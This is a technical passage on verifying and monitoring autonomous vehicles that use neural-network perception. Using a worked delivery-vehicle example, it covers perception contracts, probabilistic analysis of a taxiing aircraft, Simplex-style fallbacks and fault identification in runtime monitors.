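Suppose the delivery vehicle's planner now orders full braking when the estimated distance to a pedestrian is 35 m or less, and keeps braking until the vehicle stops. The vehicle needs 30 m to stop. If the estimate never exceeds the true distance by more than 5 m, it will be 35 m or less by the time the true distance has fallen to 30 m.

| Component | Assumptions | Guarantee |
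|---|---|---|
| Camera network | Daylight, clean lens, level camera, pedestrian in full view | The estimated distance is at most 5 m too long |
| Planner | The estimate is at most 5 m too long | Full braking begins while the pedestrian is at least 30 m away; speed never exceeds 15 m/s |
| Brake controller and brakes | Speed of at most 15 m/s, dry road, normal load | The vehicle stops within 30 m of the order |

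The network's guarantee satisfies the planner's assumption, and the planner's speed limit satisfies one assumption of the brakes. The remaining assumptions concern the environment, including the unwritten one that pedestrians step out at least 30 m ahead. The developers must justify these environmental assumptions separately or keep the vehicle out of conditions where they don't hold.

Writing the contracts down also exposes a gap, because estimates arrive only once per 0.1 s control cycle and the vehicle travels 1.5 m in that time. The estimate could be 35.1 m when the pedestrian is 30.1 m away, and by the next estimate the true distance is only 28.6 m. Unless the half-second delay already includes this wait, the network must not overestimate the distance by more than 3.5 m.

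Contracts could also reduce the work of updating a network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, proposes that engineers need not verify the complete system again if an updated network meets the same contracts as the old one. Checking the contracts would have helped with the planner that had adapted to distances 10% too short, provided somebody had noticed that it relied on this error and listed the error as an assumption in its contract. The corrected camera network would then have failed the check.

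### The missing specification

A program cannot check conditions such as "daylight" and "full view" pixel by pixel. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) point out in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* that a colour image of 1,000 × 600 pixels can take 256 to the power of 1,800,000 different values. Nobody has a formula that separates the images of a pedestrian at 30 m from the rest.

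Analysing the network itself is also difficult. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, knew of no verified control loop that used images larger than 16 × 16 black-and-white pixels. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) still says traditional verification tools need too much computation for realistic networks, although approximate methods can handle larger networks than before.

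*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) models variation in images as geometric changes. Verification tools usually allow small, independent changes to every pixel instead, which resemble few real disturbances. The paper calculates bounds on the images that each state of the system can produce, then uses them to calculate a region that contains every state the system can reach. It demonstrates the method on benchmark control tasks, which are much simpler than driving on a street.

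Most of the work on realistic networks avoids the images altogether and describes a network only by how its estimates differ from the truth.

### Perception contracts

Hsieh and colleagues derive the requirement from what the controller can tolerate. In the delivery vehicle, no single estimate matters while the pedestrian is more than 31.5 m away, because another will arrive before the distance falls below 30 m. The estimate must be 35 m or less only when the pedestrian is between 31.5 m and 30 m away. The network could report an empty road when the pedestrian is 60 m away without causing a collision, so an error limit of 3.5 m at every distance is stricter than necessary.

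A perception contract assigns to each true state *x* a set *M*(*x*) of tolerable estimates. It also needs an invariant *R*, a set of safe states that the system should never leave. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, state the two conditions compactly:

- Conformance: for every state *x* in *R* and every environment covered, the network's estimate lies in *M*(*x*).
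- Correctness: from every state *x* in *R*, any estimate in *M*(*x*) leads to an action that keeps the system in *R*.

If the system starts in *R* and both conditions hold, it is still in *R* after one step, and therefore after any number of steps. Engineers can prove correctness because they have equations for the controller and the vehicle, but they can only test conformance because they have no formal description of the images.

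Hsieh and colleagues built such sets for a simulated electric car that estimates its position and heading in a lane with a network called LaneNet:

1. They divide the possible positions and headings into up to 160 cells.
2. In each cell, they fit a linear function from the true values to the network's estimates. This captures any constant bias and gives the centre of the tolerable set.
3. An optimisation program finds the estimate closest to the centre that would make the controller steer the car further from its ideal course. The set's radius is just below that distance.
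4. They count how many of the network's estimates on test images fall inside the set, and call this share the precision.

With the smallest cells, precision exceeded 90% in several places. Each cell had at least 300 test images, so with 90% confidence the true precision is no more than 6.2 percentage points below the measured one. Precision was close to zero for a car already in the middle of the lane, where almost any error takes the car further from its ideal course. A looser invariant, which only required the deviation to stay below a limit, removed this problem. The cells where precision was still low contained states that were actually unsafe.

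Hsieh and colleagues warn that precision is not the probability that the system is safe. They sampled positions, headings and environments uniformly, but a real car spends most of its time near the middle of the lane.

*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) replaces the round sets with decision trees, which can describe more complicated shapes. A learning program proposes a tree that accepts every harmless estimate in the data. A solver then searches for an accepted estimate that would break the invariant. If it finds one, the learner uses it to propose a better tree. For a car travelling at 2.5 to 3 m/s, the method found contracts in all 40 cells. One tree compares sums of the true and estimated positions and headings with limits such as 0.163, conditions an engineer would be unlikely to write by hand.

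With the looser invariant, the contracts correctly classified 99.9% of estimates from new drives in cells where all the training estimates had been harmless, and 80 to 89% in the other cells. In some cases the solver produced only spurious counterexamples, and the researchers accepted the contract without a complete proof. The network may also violate a valid contract. Its estimates for some training images already had errors that would steer the car off the road.

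*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to a racing drone and to an aircraft landing by camera from 2,300 m away. The algorithm narrows the range of environments until it finds either a contract that keeps the system safe or a counterexample. It identified a low sun as a condition that might make the landing unsafe. By the same kind of inequality as for the "No Entry" sign detector, testers need about 34,500 independent images to show with 99.9% confidence that the true conformance is no more than one percentage point below the measured one.

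The proof requires every estimate to conform, which the statistics don't establish. If 99% of estimates conform and violations are independent, a run of 100 estimates has no violations only 37% of the time. Not every violation causes an accident, but the contract no longer rules out an accident.

*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extended the method from staying within a safe region to converging on the intended path. The researchers used it to find the conditions under which a camera-guided landing remains stable, with images from rendered simulations and Google Earth.

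While the vehicle is driving, Miao and colleagues use the contract in reverse, to infer the possible true states from each estimate. If estimates can be wrong by up to 5 m, an estimate of 38 m means that the true distance is between 33 and 43 m, and the controller acts on 33 m, the most dangerous possibility. In simulation, this prevented safety violations in 33 of 45 cruise-control scenarios in which the original system had failed. The corrected drives took 2.8% longer on average. The researchers attribute the other 12 failures to non-conformance, meaning that the set of possible states, which they had learned from data, did not always contain the true one.

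### Circular assumptions

Li, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their proof may look circular, because building the contract requires knowing which states the system can reach, and those states depend on the estimates that the contract is supposed to limit. They avoid this circularity by starting with a very broad set of states, then using the contract to prove a much stricter requirement.

Contracts between components can be circular in a more dangerous way. At a true distance of 30 m, tilting the delivery vehicle's camera down by 0.4° uses up the whole 5 m allowance. Suppose the camera network guarantees its accuracy as long as the tilt stays below 0.4°, and the developers change the planner to brake early and gently, which keeps the tilt below 0.4° as long as the estimates are accurate. Each guarantee then satisfies the other's assumption.

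If a pothole tilts the camera by 1°, a pedestrian 30 m away appears to be 46 m away. The planner then reacts late and brakes hard, and the braking keeps the camera tilted. The assumptions in both components' contracts are now false, so neither component has broken its contract.

The argument is sound only if it follows the order of events. The camera must be level at the start, its tilt up to now must determine the accuracy of the current estimate, and that estimate must determine the tilt in the next cycle. Engineers can then prove both guarantees one cycle at a time. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) uses contracts suited to such proofs, with an assumption and a guarantee that apply at every time step. To complete the proof, the developers must include the road surface among their assumptions, though the pothole can still cause harm.

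### A network's errors as probabilities

Perception contracts treat all tolerable estimates alike, however likely they are. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) instead calculated how often a network's errors would lead to an accident. They studied an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from a camera image.

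The researchers sorted positions into five classes and headings into three, then compared the network's answers with the truth on 11,108 images. The result is a confusion matrix. For heading, it gives these probabilities:

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

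They replaced the camera and network with a random draw from the matching row, and combined this with simple models of the controller and the aircraft. A program can use the resulting Markov chain to calculate the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far. The size of the chain does not depend on the size of the network.

The published probabilities illustrate the method. An aircraft that is centred and pointing straight ahead should keep going straight, but in this model it does so in only 61% of steps. It turns right in 27% and left in 12%. A single wrong turn is not an error, but a second right turn after the first exceeds the permitted angle and is. The chance of that second turn is 3.7%, so the probability of an error this way within two steps is 0.27 × 0.037 ≈ 1%. These figures describe a coarse model of an experimental system, not a real aircraft.

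The program PRISM evaluated 30 steps in less than 0.1 s. When the researchers included the statistical uncertainty of the measured probabilities, they could not get beyond four steps within two hours. They also assumed that the images were independent samples from conditions that never change.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) analyses the same aircraft system without probabilities. It assumes that the network's estimates can be arbitrarily wrong and derives the condition they must satisfy to keep the aircraft safe. The analysis requires no representative images. However, Watson, Alur and colleagues object in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) that contracts give no measure of safety when a network fails to meet them.

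### Changing light and clustered errors

Watson and colleagues divided the TaxiNet images by lighting. The network classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but 53.87% of dark ones. They then calculated the highest probability of error over two 20-step periods for an aircraft at least 90% likely to start centred and straight.

| Lighting in the two periods | Highest probability of error |
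|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| One model for all images | 30.7% |

The single model overstates the danger tenfold in good light and understates it considerably in the dark. It also resamples the lighting at every step, so conditions can switch between light and dark from one step to the next.

The order of conditions is often unknown in advance, so Watson and colleagues also derived a rule that covers any order. Suppose that every listed condition causes an error with probability at most ε, and that an aircraft that avoids an error ends the period in a state from which the same limit applies again. After *k* periods, the probability of an error is then at most

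1 − (1 − ε)*ᵏ*.

For ε = 1% and 20 periods, the limit is about 18%. It holds only for conditions on the list, so if developers have no images of snow, it does not cover snow. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses this problem by building a probabilistic guarantee from samples and then checking it against data from the environment where the system will operate.

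Using a separate model for each condition removes only part of the dependence between successive errors, because the Markov chain still draws each error independently within a period. Assuming independence could hide most of the danger for the "No Entry" sign detector, because its misses cluster in successive images.

Clustering can also reduce the danger where a single wrong estimate is enough to cause an accident, because the same number of errors then falls in fewer drives. Developers therefore need image sequences to find out whether the calculation overestimates or underestimates the danger.

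### Searching for a joint counterexample

Dreossi and colleagues developed a method that looks for failures instead of trying to prove safety. It divides the search between the network and the rest of the system:

1. Simulate the system with a network that is always right, and record the starting conditions that lead to an accident anyway.
2. Simulate it again with a network that is always wrong.
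3. Keep the conditions that are safe in the first simulation and unsafe in the second. Only there can the network's errors decide the outcome.
4. Generate images that match these conditions and look for ones that the network misclassifies.
5. Run the complete system with those errors. If there is no accident, narrow the region and repeat.

They tested this on a simulated emergency braking system with a stationary car ahead. Radar measured distances up to 30 m, and the image classifier AlexNet gave earlier warning. The researchers varied the car's position, its distance and the brightness of the image. AlexNet tended to miss a car in the middle of the road. When it missed one in a dark image, at 25 mph (40 km/h) and a distance of 40 m, the error caused a collision.

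Other errors were harmless. At 28 mph and 50 m, the vehicle avoided the car despite the misclassification. A second network, Inception-v3, failed to detect a car less than 5 m away, but the system used only radar at that distance. Testing either network alone would have given all these errors equal weight.

AlexNet is an old network, but the division of the search does not depend on the type of network. The results depend on which variations the engineers choose. They varied only three properties of an image of a desert road, so the search could not have found a counterexample involving a man carrying a ladder. As Dreossi and colleagues acknowledge, finding no counterexample does not prove that the system is safe.

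### When an assumption fails

*ScenicProver* (2025), a tool for checking systems with learned components, formally defines a contract as "assumption implies guarantee". Such an implication is true whenever the assumption is false, so if the contract for the delivery vehicle's camera network assumes daylight, the network satisfies it at night whatever it reports.

The probability that a contract is satisfied can be misleading, because a contract also counts as satisfied when its assumption fails. Suppose a network's contract assumes daylight, and the network keeps its guarantee on 90% of daytime drives. If 30% of drives are at night, it satisfies the contract on 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 93% of all drives. If half are at night, the figure rises to 95%, although the vehicle spends more time in conditions for which it has no guarantee. Developers should therefore report how often the assumption holds,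 and how often the guarantee holds when it does.

Engineers need the same care when they combine probabilities from several contracts. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* requires them to keep the assumptions attached to each figure. A detection rate from daylight and a braking distance from dry roads don't show how the system will perform on a rainy night.

On a wet road, the delivery vehicle decelerates at only 3.5 m/s² and needs about 40 m to stop. The planner starts braking 35 m from the pedestrian, so the vehicle hits the pedestrian at about 5.7 m/s even if the camera network measures every distance perfectly. No component has broken its contract, because the brakes' contract assumed a dry road.

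The developers can add a contract for wet roads that limits the speed to 12.8 m/s. The stopping distance is then

0.5 × 12.8 + 12.8²/(2 × 3.5) ≈ 29.8 m,

so the planner can still brake at 35 m and tolerate the same errors in the estimate. But the vehicle must recognise a wet road before it needs to brake, which requires checking the assumptions while it drives.

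## Monitors, fallbacks and degraded operation

A monitor is a component that checks another component or the whole system while it runs. One of its jobs is to check whether assumptions hold on the road. When a check fails, a simpler or separate function called a fallback takes over to keep the vehicle safe, usually with lower performance.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and other researchers described the Simplex architecture in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software safely while it was in use. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe its three parts:

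- an advanced controller, which performs well but which nobody can verify;
- a simple controller, which engineers can prove safe within stated limits;
- a switch, which gives control to the simple controller when the system approaches an unsafe region.

The switch only has to hand control to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe, so it does not need to check whether the advanced controller is right.

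Suppose the delivery vehicle's advanced controller is a learned planner and the simple one only applies full braking. The simple controller needs 30 m to stop from 15 m/s. If switching takes 0.4 s, the vehicle travels another 6 m before braking, so switching must start when the pedestrian is at least 36 m away. If it starts at 30 m, the vehicle hits the pedestrian at about 6.7 m/s.

A distance of 36 m is too little if the switch checks only once per 0.1 s control cycle, because the wait for the next check can add 1.5 m. The learned planner also remains in control during those 0.5 s. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², the vehicle reaches 16 m/s and needs about 41 m in total. Engineers therefore have to allow for the worst thing the advanced controller could do before the switch takes control away from it. A larger allowance also makes the switch act more often when there is no danger.

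A switch that relies on the camera network will not act if the network misses the pedestrian. Perception Simplex, an earlier design by Bansal and colleagues, therefore gives the safety channel its own obstacle detector. It uses LiDAR and conventional geometry, and it is certain to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the detection program. Suppose the delivery vehicle had such a detector with *k* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.3 m. It would detect an adult 1.7 m tall at up to 70 m, but a crouching child 0.7 m tall only at up to 20 m. To stop within 20 m, the vehicle could drive no faster than 11.9 m/s. The formula thus gives a speed limit below which the safety channel can prevent a collision with a stationary obstacle.

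### Checkers, guardians and fallbacks

In a doer/checker design, the doer plans a path and the checker accepts or rejects it. *The Safety Shell* (2023) describes the simplest version, in which the checker relies on the doer's perception of the road. This checker catches a planner that steers towards a detected obstacle, but if the camera network has missed a pedestrian, the checker approves a path straight through them. A more expensive version gives the checker separate perception.

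A checker alone can only block a bad path. A doer/checker/fallback design adds a separate channel that carries out a safe manoeuvre after a rejection. According to Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024*, an industry working group found this design the most suitable for highly automated driving and named sufficient independence between the sub-systems as a key challenge.

Mobileye's primary/guardian/fallback design generalises a majority vote among three systems. A vote works for a yes-or-no question such as whether to brake, but it can fail when the answer is a measurement, because three systems might place the centre of the lane 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 m to the left, with no two answers identical. In Mobileye's design, the primary and the fallback each estimate where the lane is, and the guardian checks whether the primary's estimate is valid. The vehicle uses the primary's estimate if it is valid and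 the fallback's if it is not.

If each part fails independently with probability ε, the probability of a wrong result is

3ε² − 2ε³,

the same as for a two-out-of-three vote. For ε = 0.001, this is about 3 in a million. If all three parts had the miss rates of the detectors in the fog example, it would be about 73 in a million.

The designs differ most in what a false alarm costs:

| Design | After a rejection | Cost of a false alarm |
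|---|---|---|
| Doer/checker | The vehicle stops or a driver takes over | An unnecessary stop or handover |
| Doer/checker/fallback | A separate channel carries out a safe manoeuvre | An interrupted trip, perhaps with hard braking |
| Primary/guardian/fallback | A second estimate replaces the first | None if the fallback's estimate is correct |

A fallback must also be ready in time. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) compares a safety path in hot standby, which runs all the time, with a fallback path in cold standby, which takes over through a switch. If a cold fallback in the delivery vehicle needs 1 s to start, the vehicle travels 15 m in that time. Hot standby avoids this delay but needs computing power throughout the trip.

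*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes a BMW design with two channels that can each drive the car. The fallback channel has its own sensors and control unit and stays in a "Ready" state while the main channel drives. The system has three fallback modes. Parts of the main channel can keep working with the fallback channel, so one failed module doesn't have to disable the rest of its channel.

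### Finding the faulty module

If the camera network reports an empty road and the radar detector reports a pedestrian, at least one of them is wrong, but their disagreement does not show which. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) separates fault detection, which means determining whether anything is wrong, from fault identification, which means determining what is wrong. It represents fault identification as a diagnostic graph that links each possible fault to the tests that could reveal it. An algorithm then looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the test results.

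Suppose the delivery vehicle also has a LiDAR detector, and a monitor compares each pair of detectors. If the camera disagrees with both others and these agree with each other, a single fault in the camera explains everything. With *N* modules that can each fail in one way, such comparisons can identify at most

(*N* − 1)/2

simultaneous faults. Two modules are therefore not enough to identify any, three can identify one, and five are needed for two. The monitor also has to compare enough of the pairs.

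The limit matters when the camera and LiDAR both miss the pedestrian. The explanation with the fewest faults is then that the radar is faulty, although only the radar is right. A vehicle that ignored the radar after this diagnosis would hit the pedestrian.

Antonante and colleagues applied the method to Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. Eighteen tests compared the outputs of the camera, LiDAR, radar and fusion modules. They looked for missing or extra obstacles, position differences of at least 2.5 m and different object classes. The number of faults that the graph can reliably identify depends on how good the tests are:

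- If every test fails whenever something it covers is wrong, the limit is five faults.
- If a test may pass when everything it compares has failed, the limit is three.
- If a test may pass whenever anything is wrong, there is no guarantee. Such tests are the easiest to build.

The best algorithm used probabilities learned from examples. It correctly judged whether each possible fault was present 93.3% of the time, but this figure includes the many cases in which the fault was absent. Of the faults it reported, 85% were real, and it found only 67% of the faults that occurred. A much cruder rule, raising the alarm whenever any test failed, was better at detecting that something was wrong. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 77% for the algorithm with learned probabilities, which sometimes dismissed a failed test as a false alarm.

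In one scenario, a deer crossed the road and the car hit it. The radar had detected the deer and the camera had not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 s before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 m/s and could have stopped in 1.4 s, but the monitor was not connected to the brakes. The alarm then stopped for a while because the deer left the radar's field of view, and the camera and LiDAR outputs matched because both missed it. A car that had stopped for the alarm and started moving again when it ended could still have hit the deer.

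### A safety channel that uses learned outputs

Perception Simplex can be too cautious. Its safety channel has no information about lanes, so it may stop the vehicle for an object beside the road. Synergistic Simplex lets the safety channel use the learned system's lane estimate. The safety channel then brakes for an obstacle in the vehicle's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane and ignores the rest. It can also alert the learned planner to a missed obstacle, which gives the planner a chance to choose another path before the safety channel brakes.

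Safety engineers usually do not let a trusted safety channel use unverified outputs. Bansal and colleagues derive an exception from a graph of how faults spread. The safety channel may use an unverified output that neither feeds the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it, such as the lane estimate. It may not use anything upstream of the detector, because one fault could then corrupt both the detector and the safety channel.

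The exception still has a cost when lane estimation and obstacle detection fail together. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane error leads to an accident by itself, *f*₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does, and *f*₃ the probability that a wrong lane estimate misleads the safety channel. When both have failed, the accident probabilities are:

- learned system alone: *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂;
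- Perception Simplex: *f*₁;
- Synergistic Simplex: *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃.

For *f*₁ = 0.1, *f*₂ = 0.9 and *f*₃ = 0.5, these are 91%, 10% and about 50%. If both failures coincide once in a million encounters, the new connection adds about 0.4 accidents per million encounters. If they coincide 25 times as often, as in fog, it adds about 10. The guarantee still holds because it never covered lane errors, as Bansal and colleagues point out, but the risk outside the guarantee increases.

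Their definition of independence is also weaker than it sounds, because it requires only that no data flow from one function to the other. In the experiments, lane and obstacle estimates came from the same end-to-end network. If the two estimates share early layers, as outputs of one network often do, a fault in those layers can reach the safety channel through the lane estimate, which is the kind of path the rule against upstream outputs is meant to prevent.

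The researchers tested the design in the CARLA simulator, with ten runs per configuration. To imitate a missed obstacle, they replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road. With an obstacle in its lane, the learned system crashed every time, while both safety designs always stopped in time. With an obstacle in the next lane, nobody crashed, but the designs differed in how often the vehicle finished the route:

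| System | Routes completed | Average time when completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

The network in these tests could not accept warnings from the safety channel, so the researchers tested that connection in a different simulator with a different planner. The vehicle completed 29 of 39 runs. No experiment combined the two connections. The safety argument also depends on working sensors and stationary obstacles, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road.

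### Monitoring an end-to-end driving system

*ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adds a monitor and a fallback to driving systems that consist of one large network. The monitor predicts how the vehicle and other road users will move over the next 3 s. It looks for coming collisions, missed stop signals and a stalled vehicle. To allow for prediction errors, it gradually enlarges the area that each vehicle may occupy.

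A gate either passes the network's planned path to the vehicle or gives control to the fallback. In the usual setting, the gate switches to the fallback for a predicted collision only if at least four of the last five checks gave a warning. The fallback then steers around fixed obstacles and adjusts the vehicle's speed to whichever road user or signal ahead restricts it most. The network regains control after 20 consecutive checks without a hazard.

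This rule is a compromise between false alarms and missed dangers. Wang and colleagues tried several settings with UniAD, one of the three networks they studied, on ten routes:

| Warnings needed for a takeover | Takeovers that were necessary | Violations preceded by a takeover | Routes finished without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| 4 of 5 | 67% | 100% | 60% |
| 8 of 10 | 60% | 50% | 20% |

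Across all three networks and 240 routes, about 64% of takeovers were necessary. The monitor missed about 6% of violations.

The paper reports that Argus raised the driving score by 150% on average and prevented 64% of violations. The 150% figure averages two very different benchmarks. On 220 shorter routes, the score rose by 54%. On 20 long routes, it rose by 247%, but only from less than 1 to about 2 points out of 100, and no system finished a route. On the shorter routes, UniAD's collisions fell from 10.7 to 4.9 per kilometre, which is still far too many for a public road.

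Timing is also a concern because the monitor needs about 365 ms per check, mostly to build a picture of the surroundings from camera images. On a real vehicle, four checks in a row would take about 1.5 s, and the delivery vehicle would travel 22 m before the takeover. The fallback's speed model also uses a comfortable deceleration of 20 m/s², roughly twice what an ordinary car can achieve on a dry road.

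The safety guarantee assumes accurate perception. When the monitor had perfect information from the simulator, UniAD finished 52% of the shorter routes without a violation, compared with 40% when the monitor used cameras. Wang and colleagues' design does not cover sensor faults.

### Commands that are safe but wrong

A vehicle can drive without endangering anyone and still fail at its job. Suppose the delivery vehicle has 5 km of battery range left and the depot is 4 km away. If the planner adds a 2 km detour that endangers no pedestrian, a collision monitor will accept it, but the vehicle will run out of power before it reaches the depot.

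Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, present a monitor that predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if the vehicle would come too close to others, miss a required checkpoint, enter a forbidden area or run out of fuel budget. They tested it in a simple motorway simulator, injecting faulty commands into 108 runs per method. The planner completed 44% of its missions alone, 44% with a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety, and 73% with the new monitor. The Simplex monitor detected none of the mission faults.

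A monitor that checked only the current state detected 41% of the mission faults but did not improve the success rate. It often reacted after the mission had become difficult or impossible to save, like a Simplex switch that acts at 30 m instead of 36 m. Looking one step ahead gave a success rate of 52%, and looking four steps ahead gave 72% with less than a third as many interventions.

On runs without injected faults, the monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, depending on how far ahead it looked. These rates are uncertain because they seem to come from only six runs per setting, as the accompanying success rates are all multiples of one sixth.

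In all 30 failed missions that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the fallback had taken over but could not rescue the mission. Driving safety failed in 24 of them. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the main limit is the ability to recover. A better fallback might have saved many of the missions, but late or missing detection by the monitor also contributed to nine of the failures.

### Degraded operation

Between normal driving and an emergency stop, a vehicle can continue with reduced speed or functions. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes three layers of fallback. After a brief failure, the vehicle continues along its last planned path. If that path is no longer safe, it follows a prepared fail-safe path, and as a last resort it makes an emergency stop. The system verifies the first two options before using them, but not the stop, because no other fallback remains. In simulation, these layers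 prevented collisions even when a component gave unsafe commands. The first layer deliberately uses old information, so it needs a check against fresh sensor data to detect a pedestrian who has since stepped out.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) applies the idea to perception. Several learned models feed a voter, with a simpler non-AI path as a backup.

Another option is to keep driving but replace a doubtful estimate with a cautious one. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) studies a vehicle that follows another. A learned component estimates the grip of the road under the vehicle in front. High grip is the dangerous case because it lets the vehicle in front stop in a shorter distance.

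Suppose the delivery vehicle follows a van, both at 15 m/s. The delivery vehicle needs 30 m to stop, so if the van can brake at *a*, the safe gap is

30 − 15²/(2*a*).

The van's maximum deceleration is the friction coefficient times 9.81 m/s². An estimated friction coefficient of 0.6 gives a gap of 10.9 m. If the uncertainty exceeds a fixed limit, a supervisor replaces the estimate with the highest plausible value, such as 1.0, and the gap grows to 18.5 m. A more flexible design uses the lowest value that the true friction is very unlikely to exceed. If that value is 0.8, the gap is 15.7 m. The limit can also vary with the situation, since a collision at walking pace does less harm.

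The vehicle thus loses some efficiency but stays in service. However, the method works only if the uncertainty estimate is reliable, and a learned component can assign high confidence to a wrong output on an unfamiliar road.

### When the safeguard shares the problem

A monitor adds its own failures to the system it protects. Let *p* be the probability that the main channel makes a dangerous mistake in an encounter, and *q* the probability that the monitor and fallback do not prevent the collision when it does. In the other encounters, let *f* be the probability of a false alarm and *c* the probability that a false alarm causes a collision. The total probability of a collision is then

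*pq* + (1 − *p*)*fc*.

Suppose the main channel makes a dangerous mistake in 1 of 1,000 encounters, and that without a safeguard each mistake causes a collision. The safeguard fails in 1 of 50 encounters, so if its failures are independent of the main channel's, 20 collisions per million encounters remain. If 10% of the main channel's mistakes have a cause that also disables the safeguard, *q*, the chance that the safeguard fails when the main channel makes a mistake, rises from 0.02 to 0.118, and 118 collisions remain. False alarms in 1% of encounters, each with a 1% chance of causing a collision, add another 100. The total is about 218 per million, still far fewer than the 1,000 without a safeguard. But if false alarms occurred in more than about 9% of encounters, the vehicle would have fewer collisions without the safeguard. Collisions caused by false alarms might be less serious, such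 as a van running into the back of a vehicle that braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, so engineers may want to weight collisions by severity.

In the vehicle's fault tree, "main channel fails" therefore moves under an AND gate with "safeguard fails", and any common cause becomes a separate branch that bypasses this gate. False alarms form another branch. The switch that passes commands to the brakes can become a new single point of failure.

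Even a perfect monitor takes up time on the shared computer. If it needs 20 ms of each control cycle, it delays braking commands, just as the camera network did in a crowded street.

What has to be independent depends on the failure that the safeguard is meant to handle:

| Shared part | How the safeguard fails | Separation needed |
|---|---|---|
| The main channel's obstacle list | The checker approves a path through a missed pedestrian | Separate evidence about obstacles |
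| Sensors, or exposure to fog and mud | Both channels miss the same pedestrian | Sensors that do not fail in the same conditions |
| Training data | Two networks overlook the man with the ladder | Different data, or a detector that needs no training |
| Computer and power | One failure stops the planner and its fallback | Separate hardware, or protected computing time if only overruns matter |
| Remote staff | Many vehicles ask for help at once, as in San Francisco | A safe manoeuvre that needs no answer |

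The main channel and the fallback cannot be completely independent, and they do not need to be. If the fallback exists to handle perception errors, it may use the same brakes as the main channel, provided engineers ensure by other means that the brakes are reliable. However, a fallback for a failed camera cannot rely on that camera to find a lay-by.

Engineers should measure *q* on natural failures of the main channel. In the tests of Synergistic Simplex, the researchers forced the learned system to ignore an obstacle in daylight and clear weather, with working sensors. Such tests show whether the safeguard can work, but they leave out causes that disable both channels. Deleting camera detections on random drives also left out such causes, and so overstated the value of the radar.

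Some safeguards avoid most shared causes of failure because they need no perception. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives the example of a lane-keeping system with a limit on its steering force. The limiter works even when the camera output is wrong, and an attentive driver can correct the moderate errors it allows. In a system that lets drivers look away from the road, nobody is ready to make that correction in time. The vehicle then has to recognise the danger itself, so its safeguard needs perception too.
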